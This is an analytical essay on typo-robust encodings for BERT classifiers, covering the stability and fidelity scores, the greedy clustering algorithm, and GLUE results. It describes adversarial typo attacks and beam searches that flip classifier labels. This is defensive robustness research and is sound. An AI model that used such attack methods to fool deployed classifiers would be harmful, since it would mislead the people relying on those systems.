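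The overlap between typo sets matters much more than their size. Reordering the seven distinct inner letters of "miserable" gives 5,040 strings, compared with only 390 one-edit variants. Reordering the inner letters of "love" gives just two strings, "love" and "lvoe". In both cases, the code makes the word share a token only with its own reorderings, so "love" and "lame" have different tokens.

Like Pruthi and colleagues' word recognizer, Nguyen and Chen's system for cleaning up misspelled text ignores the order of a word's inner letters, because it represents them by the average of their vectors.

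If no one-edit typo is to change the token of any possible string, all strings with the same first and last letters must share a token. Single edits can remove a word's inner letters one by one, then add those of any other word with the same outer letters. Such an encoding could distinguish "love" from "hate", but not from "lukewarmable" or any other string that starts with "l" and ends with "e".

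The connected component encoding avoids this collapse because its graph contains only 100,000 words. Most strings along such a path are not in the vocabulary, so they don't form links in a chain.

### Test sentences with unknown words

The proof that typos cannot change a word's token covers only words in the vocabulary. Test sentences also contain strings outside the vocabulary, and an attacker may be able to change the token of any such string.

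Suppose that a reviewer invents the word "miseracle" for a film that is both a miracle and a misery to watch. Suppose also that no chain connects "miserable" and "miracle". The attacker then has at least three tokens to choose from:

| String in the sentence | Nearest vocabulary word | Token |
|---|---|---|
| miseracle | miserable, one substitution away | that of "miserable" |
| mieracle, after deleting the "s" | miracle, one insertion away | that of "miracle" |
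| miqeracle, after replacing the "s" with "q" | none within one edit | the placeholder for a hidden word |

The enumeration from the previous section still gives the exact robust accuracy, because the program can list the variants of "miseracle" as it does for any other string. But the program now has several encodings to check, and the classifier may misclassify one of them.

Jones and colleagues report the share of test examples with only one encoding. With the connected component encoding, it averages 61.9% over their six tasks. It is highest for the film reviews in SST-2, at 86.9%, and lowest, at 40.4%, for RTE, a task in which the classifier decides whether one text follows from another. Every example with more than one encoding must contain a string outside the vocabulary, so at least 13.1% of the SST-2 examples and 59.6% of the RTE examples contain one.

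The resulting loss, the gap between standard and robust accuracy, averages 2.7 percentage points. It is 6.1 points on RTE but 0.5 points on SST-2, which Jones and colleagues call negligible. These gaps are much smaller than the shares of examples with several encodings, probably because many of the unknown strings are names or rare terms that seldom decide the label.

Adding words to the vocabulary to remove the gap can make other words share a token. If "miseracle" became a vocabulary word, it would have a single token, but the graph would gain two edges. One would connect it to "miserable", because "miseracle" is a typo of that word, and the other to "miracle", because both words have the typo "mieracle". "Miserable" and "miracle" would then be in the same component, and the classifier could no longer tell them apart by their tokens.

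Wang and colleagues prove that adding a link between two components never raises the best robust accuracy that a classifier can reach with one label per component. That accuracy stays the same only if both components have the same most likely label. Their result concerns whole inputs, but the same thing can happen with single words. Adding one rare word to the vocabulary can merge two words whose difference decides whether a review is positive or negative.

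## How is stability traded against fidelity?

The connected component encoding gives "at" and "about" the same token only because the much rarer "abet" links them. If "abet" could have more than one reachable token, "at" and "about" could each have their own, and an attacker would gain a choice of tokens only in sentences that contain "abet". Jones and colleagues use this idea in their second construction, the *agglomerative encoding*, which builds clusters by successive merges chosen by a numerical score.

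The score combines two aims. *Stability* is how consistently the typos of a word map to the same encoded token, and *fidelity* is how well the encoding keeps different words distinguishable.

### The two extremes

An encoding that gives every string the same token is perfectly stable, since no typo changes a word's token. But it preserves only the number of words in a sentence, so "the movie was miserable" and "the movie was wonderful" become the same four tokens and always get the same label.

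An encoding that gives every string its own token has perfect fidelity but offers no protection against typos. With such an encoding, "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 encodings, one for each permitted version of the sentence.

Clustering a vocabulary never quite reaches the second extreme, even if each word forms its own cluster, because a typo outside the vocabulary still gets the token of a vocabulary word. For example, "movvie" becomes "movie". With one word per cluster, the encoding works like a simple spelling corrector that ignores context. It fails when a typo is itself a word, such as "ways" for "was", or when a typo could come from several words and the writer didn't mean the most frequent one.

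Between the extremes, some words have two or three reachable tokens. The program must then check more sequences, and the attacker has more chances to find one that the classifier misclassifies.

### Counting reachable tokens

Let ρ(w) be the frequency of the word w, as a share of all occurrences of vocabulary words in the corpus. The stability score of a clustering C is

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) |R(w)|,

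where the sum runs over all vocabulary words and |R(w)| is the number of tokens reachable from w. Without the minus sign, the score is the average number of reachable tokens for a word picked at random from running text. Every word has at least one, so the score can't exceed −1, and the connected component encoding attains this maximum.

Weighting by frequency makes sense because an attacker has to work with the words already in a sentence. A word with three reachable tokens is of little use to the attacker if it rarely occurs.

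Jones and colleagues want whole sentences to be stable, and they describe stability as how often a sentence has the same encoding as all its misspellings. A small change in the share of words that keep a single token when misspelled can have a large effect on sentences. Suppose that this share is 98% in running text, and that words occur independently. A 20-word sentence then has a single encoding with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the share drops to 95%, the probability falls to about 36%.

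The score also explains why a typo outside the vocabulary gets the token of the most frequent word it could come from. Giving "aet" the token of "at" adds a reachable token to "abet", while the opposite choice would add one to the far more common "at". This rule is sensible but not always optimal. If a typo could come from three words with frequencies 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the two rarer words share a token, the rule gives the typo the first word's token. This can add a reachable token to both rarer words, which have a total frequency of 0.4. Giving the typo their shared token instead would affect only the first word, with its frequency of 0.3.

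### Measuring lost distinctions

Fidelity is harder to score, because the distinctions that matter depend on the task. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the numbers 2 and 6 can share an encoding if the task is to give the remainder after division by 2, since both leave 0. They need different encodings if the divisor is 3, since 2 leaves 2 and 6 leaves 0. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020), by a co-author of the paper, gives an example from language. For many tasks, sentences that paraphrase each other can safely have the same encoding, but a classifier that identifies authors needs the differences in style that a shared encoding would remove.

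An encoding meant for many tasks can't rely on the labels of any one of them. Jones and colleagues therefore aim to give different inputs different encodings whatever their labels, which is stricter than any single task requires.

To turn this into a score, they represent the i-th word of the vocabulary by an *indicator vector* vᵢ. It has 100,000 coordinates, all 0 except for a 1 in the i-th place. The vector μ of a cluster is the average of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency. If "at" accounts for nearly all occurrences in its cluster, μ is close to the vector of "at", which matches how a trained classifier treats the shared token. The fidelity score is

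Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(wᵢ) ‖vᵢ − μ‖²,

where μ is the vector of the cluster that contains wᵢ. The score is 0 if every word has its own cluster, and negative otherwise.

The formula becomes easier to interpret once we work out what a single cluster contributes. Let its words have frequencies p₁, …, pₘ, let P be their sum, and let S be the sum of their squares. The i-th coordinate of μ is then pᵢ/P, and the squared distance from a word's vector to μ is

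‖vᵢ − μ‖² = 1 − 2pᵢ/P + S/P².

Multiplying this by pᵢ and adding up over the cluster gives P − 2S/P + S/P, so the cluster lowers Fid by

P − S/P = P × (1 − Σ (pᵢ/P)²).

The term (pᵢ/P)² is the probability that two random draws from the cluster's occurrences both give the i-th word, so the expression in brackets is the probability that they give different words. The penalty for a cluster is its total frequency multiplied by this probability.

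The example cluster in the previous section has words that occur 900, 80 and 20 times. Two words drawn from it at random, in proportion to their frequency, differ with probability 1 − (0.81 + 0.0064 + 0.0004), or 18.3%. If the three words were equally frequent, the probability would be 66.7%.

For a cluster of two words with frequencies p and q, the cost is

2pq/(p + q).

If two words are equally frequent, the fidelity lost by merging them equals the frequency of either one. If one word's frequency, q, is much smaller than the other's, p, the loss is slightly less than 2q. Merging a rare word with a common one therefore loses much less fidelity than merging two common words.

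Jia describes fidelity as the probability that different sentences drawn from the corpus have different encodings. Fid is similar, but its second draw comes from the same cluster as the first instead of the whole corpus. Drawing both words from the whole corpus would reduce the penalty for merging two words from 2pq/(p + q) to 2pq. If each word made up one in 100,000 words of text, the penalty would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5 billion. Merging rare words would then carry almost no penalty, even if it made each of them unrecognizable half the time.

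### Merging step by step

The combined score is

Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of fidelity. Higher values of both scores are better, so the algorithm has to maximize Φ, although the paper's appendix writes the procedure as a minimization.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it always takes the best next step:

1. Put each vocabulary word in its own cluster.
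2. Find all pairs of adjacent clusters, which are clusters joined by at least one edge of the word graph. For each pair, calculate what Φ would be after a merge.
3. If the best of these merges raises Φ, carry it out and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Every merge lowers Fid because it makes words harder to distinguish. A merge raises Stab if some word could reach the tokens of both clusters, since that word now has one fewer reachable token. The algorithm never splits a merged cluster, so an early merge can rule out a better result later, which is why Jones and colleagues describe the result as an approximate optimum.

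With γ = 1, only fidelity counts, and the algorithm stops immediately with every word in its own cluster. With γ = 0, it produces the connected component encoding. As long as some word w has a second reachable token, at least one typo of w has another cluster's token, and that cluster is adjacent to w's. Merging the two raises Stab, so the algorithm can't stop until every word has a single reachable token. By the argument in the previous section, each component is then a single cluster. A cluster can't grow beyond its component, because the algorithm considers merging only adjacent clusters.

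Jones and colleagues give a running time of O(N²E) for N words and E edges. Each merge reduces the number of clusters by one, so there are at most N rounds. Each round examines at most E pairs of clusters, and calculating the change in Φ for one pair takes time proportional to N. For 100,000 words, N² is 10 billion.

Jones and colleagues' published code starts from the finished connected components and divides the work between parallel jobs. The jobs can run independently because merges never cross from one component to another. A merge in one component also doesn't affect the gain from a merge in another, since a word's reachable tokens all belong to its own component.

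### "At", "about" and "abet" at γ = 0.3

A three-word vocabulary illustrates the trade-off. Suppose "at" has frequency 0.60, "about" 0.35 and "abet" 0.05, and γ is 0.3, the value that Jones and colleagues chose. These frequencies are invented, and "abet" is far rarer in real text.

"Abet" can become "aet", which gets the token of "at", or "abot", which gets the token of "about". If the three words have separate tokens, "abet" has three reachable tokens and the other two words have one each. This gives

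Stab = −(0.60 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.05 × 3) = −1.10.

Fid is 0, so Φ = 0.7 × (−1.10) = −0.770. The same calculation for the other clusterings that the algorithm can reach gives:

| Clusters | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| at / about / abet | −1.10 | 0 | −0.770 |
| at, abet / about | −1.05 | −0.092 | −0.763 |
| at / about, abet | −1.05 | −0.088 | −0.761 |
| at, about, abet | −1.00 | −0.515 | −0.855 |

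Merging "abet" with either neighbour improves stability equally, because it reduces the number of reachable tokens for "abet" from three to two. The merge with "about" lowers fidelity slightly less, so the algorithm chooses it. The next possible merge, which adds "at", would raise Stab by another 0.05 but lower Fid by 0.43, because "at" and "about" are both common. Φ would fall from −0.761 to −0.855, so the algorithm stops.

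"At" and "about" now have different tokens, and no typo changes either word's token. An attacker can still change the token for "abet" from "about" to "at" by misspelling it as "aet". If a sentence contains "abet" once and each of its other words has only one reachable token, the program has two encodings to check.

With these frequencies, the result is the same for any γ between about 0.105 and 0.364. Below that range the algorithm merges all three words, and above it the algorithm keeps all three separate.

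### When two words merge

The scores also show when the algorithm merges two words that have no other neighbours. The thresholds below follow from Jones and colleagues' definitions but do not appear in their paper.

Let the two words have frequencies p and q, with p at least as large as q. Suppose first that they share a typo but are not typos of each other. Every shared typo gets the token of the more frequent word, so only the rarer word has a second reachable token. Merging them raises Stab by q and lowers Fid by 2pq/(p + q). The merge therefore raises Φ if

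(1 − γ) q > γ × 2pq/(p + q).

Dividing both sides by γq gives

(1 − γ)/γ > 2p/(p + q).

The right-hand side is 1 if the words are equally frequent and approaches but never reaches 2 as the second word becomes rarer. The algorithm always merges the words if γ is 1/3 or less, because the left-hand side is then at least 2, and never merges them if γ is 1/2 or more.

With γ = 0.4, which lies between these limits, the left-hand side is 1.5, so the words merge only if the more frequent one makes up less than 75% of their occurrences. The algorithm therefore merges two equally common words but keeps a common word and a rare one apart. Merging the equally common words loses more fidelity, but it also adds more stability, because the word with the second reachable token is itself common.

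If the words are one edit apart, like "was" and "ways", each can reach the other's token. The merge then raises Stab by p + q, and the condition becomes

(1 − γ)/γ > 2pq/(p + q)².

The right-hand side is never more than 1/2, so these words merge for every γ below 2/3.

| | Words that only share a typo | Words one edit apart |
|---|---|---|
| Words with a second reachable token | the rarer one | both |
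| Gain in Stab from merging | q | p + q |
| Loss in Fid from merging | 2pq/(p + q) | 2pq/(p + q) |
| Always merged if | γ ≤ 1/3 | γ < 2/3 |

At γ = 0.3, the algorithm merges both kinds of pair, regardless of the words' meaning or frequency. The agglomerative encoding can differ from the connected component encoding only in components of three or more words.

The limit of 1/3 also matters in larger components. Adding a single word of frequency r to a cluster with total frequency P and sum of squares S lowers Fid by

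r (P² + S) / (P (P + r)).

S is at most P², so the merge always lowers Fid by less than 2r. If the word can reach the cluster's token, the merge also raises Stab by at least r, so it always raises Φ when γ is 1/3 or less. Therefore, when the algorithm stops, any word still on its own has only one reachable token, as "at" does in the example.

Some very common words still share a token at γ = 0.3. Suppose u and v are one edit apart and belong to different clusters. Merging the clusters raises Stab by at least the combined frequency of u and v, and lowers Fid by at most half the combined frequency of the two clusters. With a weight of 0.7 on Stab and 0.3 on Fid, the merge is certain to raise Φ if u and v account for more than 3/14, or about 21%, of the occurrences in both clusters. "His" and "has" easily meet this condition, because few other words that begin with "h" and end with "s" are nearly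 as common.

The agglomerative encoding thus mainly separates words that are linked only through a chain of other words, such as "at" and "about". It keeps most direct neighbours merged, unless the words linking their clusters are too rare to justify the loss of fidelity.

### Merges that cost no robust accuracy

The fidelity score overstates the harm of merging two words that share a typo. Take again two words with no other neighbours, and let t be a typo they share. The attacker can replace either word with t, so a classifier is robustly accurate on a sentence containing one of the words only if it also gives the right label when t replaces that word.

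If the system always replaces both words, and all their typos, with t before classification, it still correctly classifies every sentence that the original classifier got right under all permitted typos. So for sentences of vocabulary words, merging the pair doesn't lower the best achievable robust accuracy. Merging can lower standard accuracy, because a classifier that receives only clean text could use the difference between the words.

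The same reasoning applies to any component whose words all share a typo, but not to "at", "abet" and "about", because no string is a typo of all three. Separating "at" from "about" can raise both standard and robust accuracy.

This is one reason to expect little benefit from raising γ above 1/3, where the algorithm starts to separate isolated pairs that share a typo. Separating them may help on clean text, but it can't raise the best achievable robust accuracy. The argument doesn't determine the best γ, because larger components also change with γ and a trained classifier may fall short of the best achievable one.

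### The choice of γ

Jones and colleagues chose γ = 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on the SST-2 development set, which consists of film reviews held out for such decisions. They then used the resulting clusters for all six tasks.

They also plotted standard and robust accuracy on SST-2 for several values of γ. In Jia's version of the plot, the γ axis is labeled from 0 to 0.6. As γ increases, standard accuracy rises throughout, while robust accuracy rises and then falls. The gap between them widens throughout.

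Robust accuracy is standard accuracy minus the accuracy lost to adversarial typos, so raising γ improves it only while standard accuracy grows faster than that loss. The first words to separate as γ increases are probably those like "at" and "about", where the distinction is useful in many sentences and an attacker has few typos that exploit it. Later separations still help on clean text, but they leave more of the common words with typos that change their token, so the attacker can exploit them more often.

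On the SST-2 test set, raising γ from 0 to 0.3 increased standard accuracy by 2.5 percentage points but robust accuracy by only 0.6, so typos removed about three quarters of the improvement. The test set has 1,821 reviews, so 0.6 points is about 11 reviews, a difference that could also come from chance variation between two training runs. The stronger argument for the agglomerative encoding on this task is therefore its higher standard accuracy.

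The extra distinctions also make certification more work. The share of examples with only one encoding falls from 86.9% to 65.6% on SST-2, and from 61.9% to 45.9% on average over the six tasks. It is lowest on RTE, at 25.2%. Still, most examples in both SST-2 and RTE have at most eight encodings.

According to the published code, values of γ other than 0.3 were necessary only for SST-2. The experiments therefore show that one setting can work for all six tasks, but not that it is the best setting for the five other than SST-2. A lower γ might work better for longer texts, because each additional word gives the attacker another chance to change a token, and a higher γ might work better for tasks that depend on fine distinctions.

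### What the fidelity score leaves out

Fid depends only on how often words occur, so it doesn't distinguish harmless merges from harmful ones. "Labor" and "labour" are one edit apart and mean the same thing. Sperduti and Moreo argue that a language system should process both spellings with no significant difference in performance, which makes a shared token desirable. "Amusing" and "abusing" are also one edit apart, but they mean very different things in a film review.

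Suppose that one pair of words differs only in spelling and another differs in meaning, and that in each pair one word occurs 80 times per million words and the other 20 times. The Fid penalty for merging either pair is then 2 × 80 × 20/100 = 32 per million. Fid therefore penalizes both merges equally, although only the second loses a difference in meaning.

Frequency is also a poor guide to a word's importance for the label. Merging two grammatical words that each occur 2,000 times per million carries a penalty of 2,000 per million, while the penalty for merging two adjectives that each occur 10 times per million is only 10. Yet in a film review, the adjectives are much more likely to determine whether the correct label is "positive" or "negative". The score gives the most weight to frequent words, which often contribute little to the label.

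Jia points out that BERT could in principle infer the original word from the rest of the sentence, which would reduce the damage from sharing a token. For example, "his" and "has" usually occur in different grammatical positions, so BERT may be able to tell them apart. Context helps less when both words fit the same position, as "immoral" and "immortal" do before "film". Fid ignores context and penalizes both merges based only on word frequency.

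Jones and colleagues mention that word vectors could replace the indicator vectors. Word vectors are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text, and words used in similar ways have similar vectors. For two words whose vectors are a distance d apart, the cost of merging would be

pq d²/(p + q).

Any two different indicator vectors have d² = 2, which gives the earlier formula. With word vectors, d would be small for "labor" and "labour", so merging them would reduce fidelity only slightly. But word vectors learned from context are often close together for opposites too, since words like "good" and "bad" occur in many of the same sentences. Using these vectors in the score might therefore still result in merging words that a sentiment classifier needs to distinguish.

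Jones and colleagues kept the indicator vectors to avoid additional assumptions, and they report no comparison with word vectors. Standard accuracy on SST-2 rises steadily with γ, which shows that Fid is a useful guide on that dataset but not that it selects the best merges. A score based on the labels of one task, such as sentiment classification, could keep "amusing" and "abusing" in separate clusters and ignore distinctions that don't matter for sentiment. Its clusters would suit that task, but a classifier for another task might need new ones.

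## How accurate and how robust are the encoded classifiers on standard benchmarks?

After fixing the clusters, Jones and colleagues trained BERT on encoded text for six tasks and compared it with three systems that use no encoding. On average, BERT with the agglomerative encoding classified 71.3% of examples correctly under every permitted combination of one-edit typos. Unprotected BERT classified 86.2% of clean examples correctly, but only 6.6% under attack.

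### Six tasks and a model from 2018

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled nine English tests of language understanding from existing datasets. Jones and colleagues used these six:

| Task | What the classifier decides | Texts | Examples evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is the review positive or negative? | film reviews | 1,821 |
| MRPC | Do the two sentences mean the same thing? | online news | 1,725 |
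| QQP | Do the two questions mean the same thing? | the website Quora | 40,430 |
| MNLI | Does the second text follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | ten sources, including fiction and transcribed speech | 9,815 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | Wikipedia | 5,463 |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | news and Wikipedia | 277 |

SST-2 and MRPC have public test labels. For the other four tasks, Jones and colleagues used the development sets, whose sizes come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). The MNLI size assumes they used the usual part of its development set, which has the same kinds of text as the training data.

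The evaluation excludes two GLUE tasks, CoLA and STS-B, because their scores are correlations over the whole test set, so no single example counts as right or wrong. It also excludes WNLI, partly because most models submitted to GLUE cannot beat a classifier that always gives the most common label.

Every classifier in the experiment is the smaller standard version of BERT, released in 2018. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on a newer encoder or a large language model, including in 2025 and 2026. Sperduti and Moreo describe the method from the 2020 paper, and the SST-2 classifier that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained in 2024 is also a BERT model. A stronger model would probably score higher on clean text and might infer more of the merged words from context.

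All six tasks are in English. When Zhao and colleagues tested newer models, ordinary typos did less harm in English than in most of the other languages, and considerably more in Hindi, Arabic and Russian. The English results are therefore a poor guide to how much an encoding would help in another language.

### The baselines and the search for harmful typos

The three baselines all use BERT. The first is trained on the clean texts alone, and the second on the same texts plus four randomly misspelled copies of each. The third puts the word recognizer by Pruthi and colleagues in front of BERT and substitutes the neutral word "a" for anything the recognizer doesn't recognize. Jones and colleagues trained a separate recognizer for each task on random misspellings of the training sentences. Each recognizer had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a tenth of the number used to build the encodings.

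None of these systems allows a complete check, so Jones and colleagues attacked them with a *beam search*, which changes one word at a time and keeps only the five most promising versions of the sentence after each step. It tries four random typos for words of fewer than five letters and only deletions for longer words. On "the movie was miserable", the search examines fewer than 100 of the 431,842,320 permitted versions.

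For the encoded classifiers, they ran both this search and the full enumeration of reachable encodings. Their results, in per cent of examples, were:

| System and measure | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 93.8 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 71.1 | 86.2 |
| BERT, attack | 8.7 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Random typos in training, standard | 92.2 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 83.0 | 87.4 | 63.5 | 83.1 |
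| Random typos in training, attack | 17.1 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 12.2 |
| Typo-corrector, standard | 89.6 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| Typo-corrector, attack | 53.2 | 30.1 | 52.0 | 23.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 35.3 |
| Connected components, standard | 80.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 52.7 | 72.7 |
| Connected components, attack | 80.3 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 62.6 | 71.5 | 47.3 | 70.6 |
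| Connected components, robust | 80.1 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 46.6 | 70.0 |
| Agglomerative, standard | 83.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 76.6 | 59.2 | 76.1 |
| Agglomerative, attack | 82.1 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 65.3 | 74.5 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Agglomerative, robust | 80.7 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 71.3 |

The baselines' accuracies under attack are upper bounds on their robust accuracies, because the beam search can miss typos that cause errors. We can measure how much it misses on the encoded classifiers, whose exact robust accuracies are known. With the agglomerative encoding, typos can lower accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, from 76.1% to 71.3%, but the beam search lowered it by only 2.7 points, so it found little more than half of the vulnerable examples.

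Unprotected BERT's robust accuracy is already so low that a better search for harmful typos could hardly reduce it. The typo-corrector could still lose much of its 35.3%, and Jones and colleagues expect its robust accuracy to be far lower. The agglomerative encoding's 36-point lead over the typo-corrector is therefore a minimum. With the same search applied to both systems, the lead is 38 points.

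Training on random typos helped much less, and on MRPC the extra copies even lowered attack accuracy, from 10.0% to 1.0%.

On SST-2, the agglomerative encoding with typos in every word is also 5.7 points more accurate than the recognizer was with one typo per sentence in Pruthi and colleagues' own test. Part of this difference may come from the underlying classifier, since BERT was 3.5 points more accurate on clean text in the later experiment. On clean text, the recognizer was 5.2 points more accurate than the encoding.

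The agglomerative encoding beats the connected component encoding by 3.4 points on clean text and 1.3 points in robust accuracy. (The paper's text gives 2.8 points for clean text, but that is the difference in attack accuracy.) The robust gain varies by dataset. It is largest on RTE, at 3.2 points, or nine more correct answers out of 277. On QQP, by far the largest set, the connected component encoding is better by 0.8 points. Jones and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

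### A classifier that always gives the same label

A classifier that always predicts the most common label has standard and robust accuracy both equal to the share of examples with that label. Jones and colleagues mention this baseline when they exclude WNLI, but they don't compare their own results with it.

The shares differ widely between tasks. For MRPC, ACL's *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)* lists 1,147 of the 1,725 test pairs as paraphrases, or 66.5%. The GLUE paper by Wang and colleagues describes the SST-2 classes as balanced, so 50% is a fair approximation for its test set. The shares for the other tasks come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*.

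| Task | Always the commonest label | Agglomerative, robust | Difference | Typo-corrector, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | about 50 | 80.7 | +31 | 53.2 |
| MRPC | 66.5 | 80.9 | +14.4 | 30.1 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 81.4 | +18.2 | 52.0 |
| MNLI | 35.5 | 62.8 | +27.3 | 23.0 |
| QNLI | 50.5 | 71.9 | +21.4 | 32.3 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 49.8 | −2.9 | 21.3 |
| Average | about 53 | 71.3 | +18 | 35.3 |

On five tasks the encoded classifier does much better than the constant one, so it gets useful information from the text even under the worst permitted typos. On RTE it does worse, getting 138 of 277 examples right (49.8% robust accuracy) while the constant classifier gets 146. With so few examples, chance can easily produce a difference of eight, so the encoded classifier may not really be worse, but the experiment gives no evidence that it is better.

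With the connected component encoding, the classifier does poorly on RTE even without typos. Its standard accuracy is 52.7%, exactly what it would get by always predicting the most common label. It doesn't always predict that label, though, because adversarial typos reduce its accuracy to 46.6%, which wouldn't happen if it did.

RTE is hard for this version of BERT even without the encodings. BERT scores 71.1% on clean text, far below the 93.6% that *GLUE Human Baseline* reports for the majority vote of five crowdworkers. BERT also has only 2,490 training examples to learn from what the encoded tokens mean for the task. The small training set can't fully explain the encoded classifiers' results on RTE, because they do well on MRPC, which has only 3,668 examples.

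Under attack, the typo-corrector does worse than a constant classifier on every task except SST-2, so the 36-point lead over it is easier to achieve than it seems. The 18-point lead over the constant classifier better measures what the encoding adds.

These shares are for the most common label in the evaluation data. Choosing the most common label in the training data instead would give a slightly lower share on MNLI, where the three classes are almost equally common in training. On RTE, the same label is most common in both sets, so the share is the same either way.

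### Where the accuracy goes

The agglomerative encoding's robust accuracy is 14.9 points below BERT's accuracy on clean text. Of these, 10.1 points are lost when the encoding replaces the words, even without typos. The other 4.8 points come from the encoding's remaining instability under typos.

About two thirds of the loss therefore affects ordinary users too. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many texts come from attackers. Suppose that a share *a* of the texts contains the most harmful typos and the rest are clean. The encoded classifier is then more accurate than unprotected BERT if

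71.3a + 76.1(1 − a) > 6.6a + 86.2(1 − a),

which is true when *a* is above 13.5%, or about one text in seven. Against the typo-corrector, the same calculation gives 5.5%. Both thresholds would be lower if a better search reduced the baselines' accuracy further. They would be higher for an attacker who makes only a few careless typos, since such an attacker would do less harm to BERT.

The two losses vary between tasks, as does the share of examples with a single reachable encoding:

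| Task | Loss on clean text (points) | Further loss to typos (points) | One encoding, agglomerative | One encoding, connected components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10.7 | 2.4 | 65.6% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | 3.9 | 2.9 | 50.0% | 71.6% |
| QQP | 6.3 | 3.6 | 62.7% | 72.7% |
| MNLI | 15.5 | 6.3 | 35.4% | 45.3% |
| QNLI | 12.0 | 4.7 | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| RTE | 11.9 | 9.4 | 25.2% | 40.4% |
| Average | 10.1 | 4.8 | 45.9% | 61.9% |

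With the agglomerative encoding, SST-2 has the most examples with a single encoding and loses the least accuracy to typos, while RTE has the fewest such examples and loses the most accuracy. SST-2 is the only task with one text per example; the others have two, which usually means more words and so more chances that a word has a second token.

Typos often do no harm even when an example has several encodings. On SST-2, 34.4% of reviews have more than one encoding, but typos turn a right answer into a wrong one for only 2.4% of all reviews, or about one in 14 of those with several encodings. The figure is one in 17 for MRPC and one in eight for RTE. For the other examples with several encodings, the classifier either was already wrong on the clean text or gives every encoding the right label.

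### Results for reordered letters

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with an attacker who can put a word's inner letters in any order. The exact code for this attack merges only reorderings of the same word and gives a sentence and all its attacked versions the same encoding, so standard, attack and robust accuracy are identical.

| Task | BERT, standard | BERT, attack | Encoded, standard and robust | Loss on clean text |
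|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 28.1 | 93.2 | 0.6 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 15.9 | 87.7 | 0.0 |
| QQP | 91.2 | 33.0 | 86.9 | 4.3 |
| MNLI | 84.3 | 4.9 | 75.9 | 8.4 |
| QNLI | 88.9 | 6.2 | 83.4 | 5.5 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 5.8 | 61.4 | 9.7 |
| Average | 86.2 | 15.7 | 81.4 | 4.8 |

The search against BERT was again a beam search, with only five random reorderings for each word. It still reduced BERT's average accuracy to 15.7%, compared with 81.4% for the encoded classifier. On SST-2 and MRPC, complete protection against this attack barely lowered accuracy. Even on RTE, the encoded classifier is 8.7 points better than the constant one.

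On clean text, this encoding loses 8.4 points of accuracy on MNLI and 9.7 on RTE. Any loss is surprising, and shared tokens can hardly explain losses this large, because few English words are reorderings of each other like "trial" and "trail". A likelier cause is that many words outside the vocabulary become the same placeholder.

The connected component results support this explanation. With that encoding, an example can have several encodings only if it contains unknown strings, so at least 59.6% of RTE examples, 54.7% of MNLI examples and 45.4% of QNLI examples contain them. These three tasks lose the most when the encoding guards against reordered letters. The share is at least 27.3% for QQP, which loses 4.3 points, and 13.1% for SST-2, which loses 0.6. MRPC doesn't fit the pattern, because it loses nothing even though at least 28.4% of its examples contain unknown strings.

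If unknown strings lower accuracy by the same amount under the encoding for one-edit typos as under the one for reordered letters, merging words would account for only about half of the 10.1 points lost on clean text. It would account for nearly all of the loss on SST-2, but only about two of the 11.9 points lost on RTE. The estimate is rough because the encoding for one-edit typos can give an unknown string the token of an unrelated word, while the encoding for reordered letters does so only if the string and the word have the same letters.

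### Why MNLI loses more than MRPC

The agglomerative encoding lowers clean-text accuracy by 15.5 points on MNLI but by only 3.9 on MRPC. Jones and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

Encoding lowers accuracy less on MRPC (3.9 points) than on MNLI (15.5 points), partly because BERT has less accuracy to lose on MRPC. It beats a constant classifier by only 21.2 points there, compared with 49.1 on MNLI. The encoded classifier keeps 82% of this margin on MRPC and 68% on MNLI, a much smaller contrast than the drops in points suggest. It keeps 78% on QQP, 76% on SST-2 and 69% on QNLI, but only 35% on RTE. The relative loss is therefore largest on RTE, although accuracy falls by more points on MNLI.

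As further evidence, MNLI lost 8.4 points with reordered letters and MRPC lost none, so a large part of the difference between them appears even when the encoding merges hardly any words.

The rest is conjecture. Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases may depend largely on which words they share. Encoding preserves these matches because it gives a word the same token in both sentences, though merging words can also create false matches. In an example from MRPC, both sentences say that a man named Amrozi accused his brother of "deliberately distorting his evidence", and each of these words gets the same token in both. This consistency would also explain why the unknown strings in MRPC do so little harm, since a name that becomes the placeholder in one sentence also becomes the placeholder in the other.

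However, BERT must use more than shared words. ACL lists a simple method that compares the weighted word counts of the two sentences, and its accuracy on MRPC is 65.4%, slightly below the constant classifier's. The method wasn't trained on the labels, so its score probably understates how accurate a trained classifier could be with the same information.

In MNLI, a single word often decides the answer. "None of the guests stayed" contradicts "Nine of the guests stayed", but "none" and "nine" are one edit apart, so they share a token in the connected component encoding. The classifier therefore receives the same sentence twice. The agglomerative encoding also merges most such pairs.

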